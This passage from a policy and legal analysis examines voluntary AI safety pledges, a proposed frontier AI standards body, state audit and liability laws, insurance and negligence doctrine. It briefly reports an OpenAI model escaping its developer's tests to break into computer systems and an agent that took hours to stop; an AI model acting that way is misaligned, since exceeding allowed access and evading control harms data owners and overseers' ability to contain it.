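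Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. Google, one of its rivals, did not wait and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough to continue. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. These criticisms are fair, but some evidence suggests the delay is real. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Tech Trenches accepts that a false statement there would carry legal risk, so securities law made the company's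 account of its voluntary delay more believable.

The delay did not visibly hurt Anthropic's standing with investors. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution.

None of these delays came from a shared rule. They show that a developer will sometimes accept a disadvantage that its rivals do not, which the simple game without liability would not predict. But OpenAI acted after a failure of its own, and may have feared lawsuits or new laws. In *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, OpenAI acknowledged that its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether rivals followed comparable standards. A developer in that position may be less willing to pause next time.

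Amodei has described one way good practice spreads without any agreement. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates will praise a practice merely to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the other employers. Recruitment probably influences developers, since they compete for a small number of researchers, but it will do less to spread precautions that researchers find tedious.

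Outside assessment is a better-documented example. In September Amodei called for evaluators to have access similar to employees', and Altman promised to do the same. By the end of November METR had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and OpenAI had announced its own scheme with four organisations. The access falls short of what some researchers wanted. Even so, in about ten weeks two competitors had begun a practice that no American statute required.

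### The planned Standards Authority

On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a more permanent arrangement, an American standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

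The phrase "up to thirty days" would need redrafting before it could serve as a standard of care, because it sets no minimum testing period. A developer that submitted its model two days before launch could claim to have complied.

The White House considered a similar plan in July, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent involved, but it stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. On 9 September, OpenAI promised to build a voluntary effort "with or without government support" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Six days later, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea, according to The Straits Times (2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

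Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, based on unnamed sources, that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the body's standards would cover how developers test models before release and report safety incidents, and how outside auditors get certified. Nobody has said what enforcement powers it would have.

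Press accounts disagree on how far the plan for an AI standards body has got. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) said the companies were considering such a body, while The Information described the plan as moving forward. The companies' statements indicate that they have not launched it. In September, OpenAI confirmed only that work was under way. Its statement of 30 November offers a "starting point" for shared standards and does not mention an operating body.

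Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. Cohere later joined the Paris declaration, whose signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, so he seems to object to standards that three competitors write without the others.

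The Council on Foreign Relations also warns that companies that pay for their own evaluation may get lenient results, as happened with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It adds that a body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies, and that it would need guaranteed access to the models, which developers now grant one release at a time. To protect the body's independence, the Council would let companies pay for shared testing tools but not for defining what "safe" means. A voluntary body would therefore need other funding before it could write its first standard.

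OpenAI also supports Appia, a separate project to turn international standards into practical assessment criteria, described in OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. If Appia's specifications are detailed enough, the Authority could adopt them and spend less time drafting its own.

### What FINRA gets from statute

FINRA is a private organisation, but its most important power comes from Congress. The Securities Exchange Act requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the American public to belong to it, so a broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business. Expulsion from a voluntary Standards Authority would not stop an AI developer from releasing its next model.

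Congress also requires a body like FINRA to have rules for disciplining its members, with penalties including fines, suspension and expulsion. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve most of such a body's rules and can review and reduce its penalties. This supervision protects the public from lax regulation and members from unfair treatment. The Authority would have no such supervisor unless the government agreed to provide one.

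FINRA's power over brokers depends almost entirely on the rule that they must be members. It cannot issue subpoenas, so it gets documents from brokers mainly because it can suspend or bar those who refuse. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that it could not sue to collect its fines, so it can make brokers pay only if they want to stay in the industry.

The AI companies could copy part of this by signing contracts to hand over models for testing, pay a fixed sum for each missed deadline and let the Authority publish its findings. These terms would bind only the companies that signed, and a company could leave once its current obligations ended. Hassabis's second stage, in which testing becomes a condition of release, would need a law, because companies cannot ban an outsider's product by agreement.

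The leading developers do not claim that their own standards are enough. Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei called for the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. A careful developer has a commercial reason to call for regulation, since a law would also bind its rivals, but the view that voluntary standards are not enough is consistent with the record of pledges that weakened as competition increased.

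### Three agreements in the autumn of 2026

Governments and companies reached three more agreements between September and December. The table compares them with the earlier promises.

| Agreement | Companies | Most specific term | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 in the end | Attack-style testing before release, of no stated length | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 in the end | Publish a framework by February 2025 | No penalty |
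| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | Unknown |
| Paris declaration, 9 November 2026 | Seven or ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI | Be able to shut a model down | No announced sanctions |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | Six named at the launch, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | None with a number or a date | No penalty |

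The White House Accord is the most specific of the three. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, lists the deadlines that the administration's AI task force set when it met the signatories on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls to stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

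LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but says nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The White House's own wording is softer in places, such as where it says companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

A jury could easily decide whether a developer had hired an auditor by 31 December. It would find it harder to judge whether the auditor did anything useful, because the published terms do not specify what the auditor must examine, what access it gets or whether it can delay a release. Each company also writes its own minimum standards. The developer in the hospital case could have met every deadline and still released the model with the same weak filter. The Accord would help the families more if the developer had ignored it,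 because five other companies would have shown that hiring an auditor was practicable.

In the Paris declaration, according to the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down their systems when things go wrong. They also agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and risks. Global News reports plans for a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, so that people could compare models. The repository could become useful evidence of industry custom, unless companies treat all the important results as too sensitive to publish.

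BetaKit reports that ten companies joined, while Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), which relies on the French presidency, counts seven. The declaration was open to new supporters, so the two may have counted at different times. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. The French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the contents, but that they would never work without regulators to follow up.

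The signatories also want governments to create legal frameworks that give AI companies "certainty" and protect citizens after large-scale damage. Supporters of a shared standard want a similar bargain. However, the commitments themselves provide little certainty, because the published accounts do not specify how much independent testing is enough or how quickly a company must shut down a model.

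The Dumfries House Principles are much more general. King Charles III presented them at Buckingham Palace after a first meeting with technology companies at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended. Under the ten principles, for example, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and humans must make any decision to kill or convict someone. The Ditchley Foundation, the British charity that published them, says they are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation.

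The companies probably endorsed the principles without signing them, though reports conflict. LaCasse, citing the BBC, refers to signatories. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* says only that companies agreed on the principles, and Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes them as "developed with" the companies. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), which is not a strong source, states that none formally signed and that the BBC had reported agreement. It also relays a comment from royal sources to the news agency PA that the companies showed their support by helping with the drafting and attending the reception. The palace would have had little need to cite attendance as evidence of support if the companies had signed.

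In a negligence case, the vague wording matters more than the missing signatures. One principle, as quoted in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The hospital families could cite it against a developer that helped to draft it and later denied owing strangers any duty of care. A judge would probably give it little weight, because a company can accept moral responsibility without accepting a legal duty. If the case reached a jury, the principle would not help jurors decide whether six weeks of testing had been enough.

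## How laws, certificates and insurance can back a standard

Companies can leave or ignore a voluntary agreement, but legislators can attach consequences to the same promises. They can require developers to publish a safety framework, or to hire an auditor as well. They can also reward compliance in court by letting a jury hear about an audit, telling it to presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, or stopping victims from suing at all. The table orders these tools by how much they help a developer in court.

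| Tool | Who writes the standard | Who checks | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act) | The developer | State officials | It avoids fines |
| Compulsory audit (Illinois's SB 315) | The developer | An auditor it hires | It avoids fines and has a report to show |
| Evidence in court (California's SB 813) | A state agency identifies standards | An outside auditor, if the developer wants one | A court can consider the audit |
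| Rebuttable presumption (an option in Dean Ball's proposal) | A licensed private body | The same body | Victims must overcome a presumption of care |
| Immunity for misuse (Ball's main proposal) | A licensed private body | The same body | Victims of misuse can rarely sue |
| Immunity for catastrophes (Illinois's SB 3444) | The developer | Nobody | It pays only if it acted intentionally or recklessly |

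The last row combines the greatest protection with the weakest checks, which helps explain why that bill attracted so much criticism.

### Three state laws on frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state, usually within fifteen days, and must not make materially false statements about how they are carrying out the framework. Each violation can be fined up to $1 million. In the invented example of a delayed release, four more weeks of testing cost $40 million, so a developer that skipped promised tests to launch on time could save far more than the fine.

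New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed this group of state laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual outside audit, a check that the other two laws lack. Duball and White's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* describes the requirement as the first of its kind. The state legislature passed the bill in May 2026. By July, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813, the governor had signalled that he would sign it. The bill covers large-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Auditors can see any material they reasonably need, and must report on the developer's internal controls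 and on any significant departure from the law's requirements. The attorney general can read the full report, and the public gets a summary.

These audits mainly test whether a developer follows its own framework. If the developer in the hospital case had promised six weeks of testing by its own staff, an auditor could confirm that it kept the promise without asking whether outsiders should have tested the model too. The audit would be much more useful if the framework had to meet a shared standard, because the auditor could then check the developer against requirements the developer had not written.

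Victims cannot use SB 53 to claim compensation. Only California's attorney general can sue for the fines, although the law gives whistleblowers some rights of their own. MultiState says all three state laws are enforced in nearly identical ways, so victims probably cannot sue under the New York or Illinois law either. An earlier version of the Illinois bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable for serious harm to children, but accounts of the Illinois law, SB 315, describe it as covering catastrophes. Victims can still bring ordinary negligence claims and use the published frameworks as evidence.

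### Ball's exchange of oversight for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes that a legislature set up a commission to license private standards bodies with technical expertise and independence from the industry. Each body would write its own safety and security standards, and developers could choose to join one. The body would audit its members every year and certify those that met what Ball calls a heightened standard of care. While certified, a developer would be protected from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. Ball was a fellow at Fathom and two other institutes when he wrote the paper, and Ziosi and colleagues list him as now working at OpenAI.

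Under Ball's proposal, the hospital families would almost certainly lose their case against a certified developer. Certification does not protect a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, but six weeks of testing and an imperfect filter are unlikely to amount to any of these. The families could still sue the attacker, but they would recover damages only if he could be found and had the money to pay.

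The protection also would not have covered OpenAI's July break-in, because the model escaped from the company's own tests and no customer misused it. Claims under consumer protection and civil rights statutes would survive too. Companies and plaintiffs could still dispute what counts as "misuse". In the *Raine* case, OpenAI has argued that the teenager's own misuse of ChatGPT contributed to his death, so a company might try to claim the protection in some of the chatbot suits as well.

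Ball also offers weaker versions in case legislators find full protection too generous. The shield could stop at a limit, such as $500 million of property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that limit, certified developers could get either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. The presumption could also replace the shield entirely, though he expects that some companies would then choose not to join.

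A presumption of due care may protect a developer less than it seems to. The victim in a negligence case already has to prove that the developer was careless, so presuming care until the victim proves otherwise doesn't change the burden of proof. The presumption would help the developer more if the statute also required unusually strong proof to overcome it, or if judges used it to dismiss weak cases early. Legislators who want a middle course between treating compliance as evidence of care and granting immunity would need to specify exactly what a victim has to prove.

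### Whether negligence law already does enough

A reader commenting on Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, objected that companies can already tell a jury that they complied with industry standards, and that a safe harbour would merely stop the jury from disagreeing. The reader asked why a court should treat compliance as conclusive before anyone has seen the standards, when the companies writing them have a financial interest in making them easy to meet. If a careless developer injures a stranger and doesn't have to pay, the stranger bears the loss, although the developer could have prevented it much more cheaply.

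The objection was to a simple version, in which companies or a standards body would set the rules. The reader thought a version with public oversight looked much better, and Ball's paper includes such oversight. But the point about juries still applies, because a commission can check that a private body is competent and still not foresee every way its rules might prove inadequate.

Ball replied that society already relies too heavily on tort law, which he called a burden on businesses everywhere, and that judges and juries should not decide highly technical questions. He also cited empirical research that casts doubt on whether liability makes companies take precautions. In his paper, he adds that juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and that victims receive only about half of the money awarded, while most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. The first important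 rules for frontier AI might come from whichever case happens to reach trial, and Ball fears that one bad ruling could delay American developers for months in a race with China.

The high cost of litigation is a good reason to reform compensation, but a weaker reason to grant developers immunity. Ball compares tort law with the federal vaccine injury programme, which he says delivers an estimated 85% of damages to victims. That programme pays people who can no longer easily sue a manufacturer. Ball's proposal has no such fund, so victims of misuse would avoid legal fees but receive nothing from the developer. The newsletter reader thought it would be better to reduce legal costs, since they hurt an injured individual more than a large company.

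Ball's argument about unpredictability is stronger. A developer can foresee some misuse of a general-purpose model in almost any human activity, so it is hard to say where liability would stop. He compares developers with telephone and electricity companies, which generally are not liable for their customers' crimes. But AI developers have more control over misuse than an electricity company does, because they train their models to refuse certain requests and, if they host the models, can watch for suspicious accounts. Ball also notes that many industries with this protection are heavily regulated. His private bodies would have to supply much of that regulation for the comparison to hold.

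The experience of car manufacturers gives some idea of what developers might gain from following a standard without a safe harbour. Another reader of the newsletter said that car manufacturers follow detailed international software standards and have somewhat independent assessors confirm it. In Europe, this helps them show that they used the state of the art. American manufacturers do much of the same work, partly so that they can export, but complain that people still sue them at home. This is one person's impression, though it fits the usual American rule that compliance is evidence of care, not conclusive proof.

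### Verifiers that compete by being lenient

Ball wants several private bodies to compete, so that they will find cheaper and better ways to check developers. The danger is that developers will choose the least demanding body. To prevent this, he would let the commission revoke the licence of a body that ignores its members' failures. Every developer certified by that body would then lose its protection, including those that did nothing wrong, so a careful company would have a reason to avoid a lax verifier.

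The threat of revocation deters developers from choosing a lenient verifier only if losing protection is expensive. Suppose that a strict verifier costs a developer $20 million a year, including the cost of meeting its rules, and a lenient one costs $5 million, a saving of $15 million. If protection is worth $200 million a year and revocation would remove it for a full year, the developer should choose the strict verifier if it thinks the annual chance of revocation is above 7.5%. But if it could get a new certificate within a month, revocation would cost it only about $17 million, and the lenient verifier would be cheaper unless the annual chance of revocation was above about 90%.

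Legislators would therefore have to decide how quickly a developer could move to another verifier, and whether revocation affected lawsuits over past harm. If it applied only to later harm, a developer would stay protected from lawsuits over the accident that had exposed the verifier. If it also applied to past harm, careful companies could face large claims because of someone else's mistakes, and might decide that the scheme was too risky to join.

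A commission might also hesitate to revoke a verifier's licence. If the verifier had certified four of the five largest developers, revocation would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball accepts that revocation is a blunt penalty and intends it for serious misconduct. The power to fine a verifier, or suspend its right to take new clients, would let a commission penalise ordinary laziness as well.

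Rules about payment remove only part of the pressure on auditors to report favourably. A flat fee stops a developer from paying more for a good result, but an auditor may still lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that no evaluator would depend on one developer. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the proposal would also leave evaluators largely free to publish their criticisms. Outsiders could then notice if an evaluator never found anything wrong.

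### What California enacted

Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, a bill based on a version of this idea. In its approach, which supporters call a market for verification, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as safety and security, and independent experts check whether an AI system achieves them. This gives the government more say over the goals than Ball's proposal, in which private bodies would write their own standards with little direction.

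An early version of the bill would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to a Senate committee's analysis from April 2025. Private bodies chosen by the attorney general would have issued the certificates and, according to the law firm Pillsbury, could also have withdrawn them. At least one other draft from 2025 seems to have offered a rebuttable presumption instead, judging by a summary on BillTrack50.

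By June 2026 the bill no longer included the immunity. It would have created a seven-member commission to write two levels of standard. One would have tested whether a system complied with state law, and the other whether it went substantially further. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, and that it was unclear whether the standards would be advice or regulation.

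The final law drops the commission and both levels of standard. It instructs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations". The agency must first consult working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It can draw on existing standards and best practices, so a standard written by developers could influence its criteria. Senator McNerney's office says the law takes effect on 1 January and describes the scheme as voluntary.

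Certification has a modest effect in litigation. The text on GovBuddy makes an audit relevant evidence in a suit over harm from an AI system. It creates no presumption or immunity, so a jury can hear that an independent organisation audited the developer and still find the developer careless. Courts would probably have admitted much of this evidence anyway, so the clause mainly makes it harder for the other side to exclude the audit.

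The clause can help victims too. It refers to the fact that somebody performed an audit, whatever the result, so the hospital families could point to an audit that had warned the developer about its filter. But under the law, failing to meet a standard does not create liability by itself. The families would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently and that the failure led to the deaths.

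The law's definition of an audit also limits what a good result proves. A "covered" audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A developer could have excellent controls and still release a model whose filter an ordinary criminal could defeat. Certification in the chemical industry had a similar problem, as auditors looked at management systems and pollution did not measurably fall.

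A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors must sign a statement that they followed the rules, and may not take an assignment if a financial or personal interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The state can remove auditors who break the rules from the register and refer them to the attorney general. The law's digest mentions no special effect for an audit in court, so developers have to rely on SB 813 for that.

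Legislators relaxed one of the rules on auditors' independence. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from working for a company within twelve months of auditing it, but the final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a leading developer soon after auditing it could still be tempted to write a lenient report.

SB 813 has its own safeguards against leniency. A verifier can charge market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result, and its operations and management must be independent of the company it assesses. The agency must also create procedures for suspending verifiers that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. Because an audit gives a developer only a piece of evidence, developers have less reason than under Ball's proposal to look for a lenient verifier, or to hire one at all.

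### Illinois's SB 3444

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, offered much stronger protection with fewer conditions. A frontier developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that the term covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. It included harm from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that AI had helped someone create or use.

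In return, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements adopted by the European Union, or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. A company that had already accepted such obligations might have got the protection without doing anything new. The law would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

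OpenAI supported the bill, telling Wired that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. A supporter could add that a company facing unlimited claims after a catastrophe might keep a useful model off the market, and that the bill still penalised recklessness. Developers would also have had a consistent rule to plan around, at least in Illinois.

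Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Two law professors whom Munis interviewed also criticised it. Anat Lior said the bill set the bar very low, since defendants are typically liable for harm from highly dangerous activities even if they were not at fault. Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible", because developers would get almost complete protection from claims over extreme events in exchange for meeting a weak requirement.

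Lior compares the bill with strict liability, which courts may well decline to apply to AI. But the bill also required less care than ordinary negligence law does. A developer that carelessly skipped a test would normally have to pay for the harm this caused. Under SB 3444 it would have paid only if a court found the omission reckless, meaning roughly that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Munis reports that the bill did nothing to enforce the safety plan, so a company could have published a plan with very low requirements and still claimed the protection. Like the lax safe harbour in the earlier numerical example, the rule would have been clear but given developers little reason to take more care.

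The size threshold made the incentives even stranger, because the shield would have protected developers only when the harm was large, which is when the public most needs them to be careful. The developer in the hospital case could have faced a negligence claim over two deaths, because they fell below the threshold. If the same attack had seriously injured 200 people, the shield would have applied.

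Very large losses arguably call for different treatment, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and insurers will not sell unlimited cover. A legislature could cap damages, require insurance or set up a compensation fund, but SB 3444 did none of this for victims.

In April the bill was still before a Senate committee, and experts told Munis it was unlikely to pass. The following month Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disavowed the liability provision. The company said some people had mistaken its support for the bill for support for having no liability at all. OpenAI and Anthropic then both backed SB 315, which requires audits and omits the liability shield, and the legislature passed it before the end of May.

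### Federal proposals

A federal law could give developers a single rule across the country, which no state can do. As with Ohio's cybersecurity law, legal protection in one state does not stop victims from suing in another. Ball would therefore prefer Congress to enact his scheme.

In its legislative recommendations of March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully. That would help a developer in a case like the hospital attack, though its effect on ordinary negligence suits would depend on how Congress defined a penalty. Unlike Ball's proposal, the request did not make protection depend on a certificate. The White House Accord that followed in September is voluntary and cannot change state tort law.

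Two Senate bills introduced in 2025 would change developers' liability in quite different ways. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish technical information about those systems. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones in federal court. Either bill would give developers more legal certainty, but they would be much more exposed to liability under the AI LEAD Act.

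The Great American AI Act is closer to the independent verification model. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published it as a discussion draft in June 2026. A federal centre would license verifiers, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year to check their compliance and judge whether their safety frameworks were adequate. Judging adequacy goes further than Illinois's audits, because the verifier could criticise a weak framework even if the company had followed it fully.

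The federal centre could also discipline verifiers and refer problems to the attorney general. The Assembly committee's summary of the draft mentions no immunity for developers that pass, so they would benefit by avoiding trouble with the government. Congress had not settled the matter by September, when Senator McNerney's office justified California's law by saying that the federal government was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks.

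### When a broken promise is deception

A developer can also face legal action over a standard that no legislature has adopted, if it misleads customers about following it. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the commission can act if a company makes a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or wait until somebody is hurt.

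Suppose the developer in the hospital case had advertised that outsiders attacked its filters before every release. If it skipped the outside tests and left the claim on its website, the commission could argue that it had misled customers who cared about security. The case would depend on whether the tests took place, so nobody would need to decide whether six weeks of internal testing was reasonable care.

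The commission has already used this power to enforce voluntary standards. It brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for handling Europeans' personal data. A shared AI standard with a public list of members would be easy to enforce in the same way, at least against companies that falsely claimed to be certified.

Vague promises are much harder to enforce. If a company says it "aims to" test its models thoroughly, a short test does not clearly make the statement false. A company can also change its policy openly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause, and customers who can read the new version have less reason to feel deceived. The commission would have a better case if a company ignored a specific promise while continuing to advertise it.

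The penalties for a first offence can be mild. In 2020 the commission accused the video service Zoom of misleading users about its encryption, and the settlement required better security but no payment. Companies that break a settlement order risk much larger penalties. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the commission accused it of violating an earlier privacy order. A developer might therefore treat its first case as a warning and take the second very seriously.

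Victims cannot sue under the federal act, and the hospital patients were not the developer's customers anyway. Many states have similar consumer laws that do allow private suits, though their terms vary. California's attorney general can also act more directly under SB 53, which specifically bans false statements by large developers about following their safety frameworks.

As in negligence cases, this kind of enforcement gives lawyers a reason to weaken a company's promises. The state laws partly solve this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but the companies can still word it cautiously.

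### What insurers can demand

An insurer can enforce a standard without a new law by asking developers about it before selling them a policy. It can charge less to a developer that has a certificate, decline to cover a developer, or refuse to pay a claim if the developer lied about its tests. Unlike a jury, an insurer sets its terms before an accident, while the developer can still change its plans.

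A discount on premiums may not be enough to persuade a developer to meet the standard. Suppose a developer wants $500 million of cover, and an insurer puts the annual chance of a full claim at 2%, or 1% if the developer meets the standard. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the annual premium would be $10 million, or $5 million for meeting the standard. If compliance costs $8 million a year, the developer saves $3 million a year by paying the higher premium instead. The insurer has more influence if it refuses to cover developers without a certificate, provided customers or investors insist on seeing a policy.

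Insurers have few past claims from which to estimate these chances, and uncertain law makes the task harder. Ball describes how American liability law had caused a panic in the insurance market by the 1980s, when vaccine and aircraft makers, doctors and day care centres struggled to find or afford cover. A shared standard would help insurers check precautions, but jury awards would be no easier to predict.

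Insurers became more cautious in 2025 and 2026. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American policies, issued optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover, starting in January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked regulators to approve their own exclusions, though one of them, AIG, said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. The newspaper had also reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another of its sources put the amount much lower. Either amount is far less than the cost of the $200 billion catastrophe in Ramakrishnan's example.

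AI is hard to insure partly because one fault can harm many customers at once. An insurer can cover thousands of houses because they seldom burn down on the same day. If thousands of businesses use the same model and someone discovers how to use it to attack them, they may all claim in the same week. A standard that halved the chance of such an attack would be valuable, but the claims from a single attack might still bankrupt an insurer.

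Some insurers see a business opportunity in smaller risks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, combines a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, with audits and insurance. Its customers are mainly businesses that sell or use agents, and their losses are easier to limit than those of a frontier developer. Unlike a verifier that only collects a fee, the company loses money if agents that pass its audit cause expensive accidents, so it has a reason to keep its standard demanding.

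## Whether reasonable care is the right test

Certificates, audits and insurance discounts all reward developers for taking care. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, objects that care is the wrong test for frontier AI. His argument rests on three premises:

1. Courts in negligence cases ask whether the defendant took known precautions, and seldom whether it should have undertaken the activity at all.
2. The best known precautions may leave a large risk.
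3. A defendant that took those precautions does not pay for the harm that follows.

If all three are true, a developer can meet every agreed standard and still impose a large risk on strangers, who bear the loss when something goes wrong.

Weil illustrates the first premise with a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Similarly, Weil expects courts not to examine the decision to train and release a powerful model.

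Ramakrishnan rejects this premise because he thinks a release can itself be careless. He also looked for suits in which a developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour, and found none. Developers claim instead that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in the *Raine* case. Their lawyers may not expect the first defence to work, but no jury has tested it. A shared standard might even make Weil's premise truer, because both sides will argue about the agreed list of precautions, and the decision to release may get less attention than it would now.

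To support the second premise, Weil quotes a letter in which Anthropic told California legislators that "best practices are the subject of original scientific research". A developer could install the best safeguards available, and a criminal could still use its model to shut down a city's power grid. The responsible choice might be to hold the model back until the science improves. The incidents of 2026 support this premise less than they seem to, because in at least one of them the company took hours to stop an agent it had already detected, which a jury could easily call careless. The premise is more convincing for filters against misuse, since attackers keep finding ways around them.

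### The test for abnormally dangerous activities

Weil would replace negligence with strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Under the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common usage.

Training a frontier model seems to meet the second condition today, because few companies can afford the computing power. Ramakrishnan expects this to change as more developers, including foreign ones, build models with dangerous capabilities. The first condition is already open to dispute, because a judge would have to find that the risk stays high despite good precautions.

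Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to companies that sell dangerous things, as opposed to the people who use them. In a 1985 case against the gun maker Freedom Arms, Oregon's supreme court held that the rule applies only if the danger comes from the activity itself, not from improper use.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, applied the doctrine of strict liability for ultrahazardous activities to OpenAI's July break-ins. He argued that nobody can fully remove the risk advanced models pose to computer systems, and that strict liability would spare juries from having to decipher current research to decide what care was reasonable. The company hosting a model and the person using it might both be liable. But he conceded that a court might disagree, because judges have traditionally reserved the doctrine for injuries and property damage,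 not stolen data or financial loss.

The doctrine would be easiest to apply to a model that escaped from its developer's tests and injured people. The July break-ins and the hospital case each fit only part of the doctrine. The danger in July came from OpenAI's own tests, but the reported harm was to data. Two patients died in the hospital case, but the danger came from a criminal's misuse.

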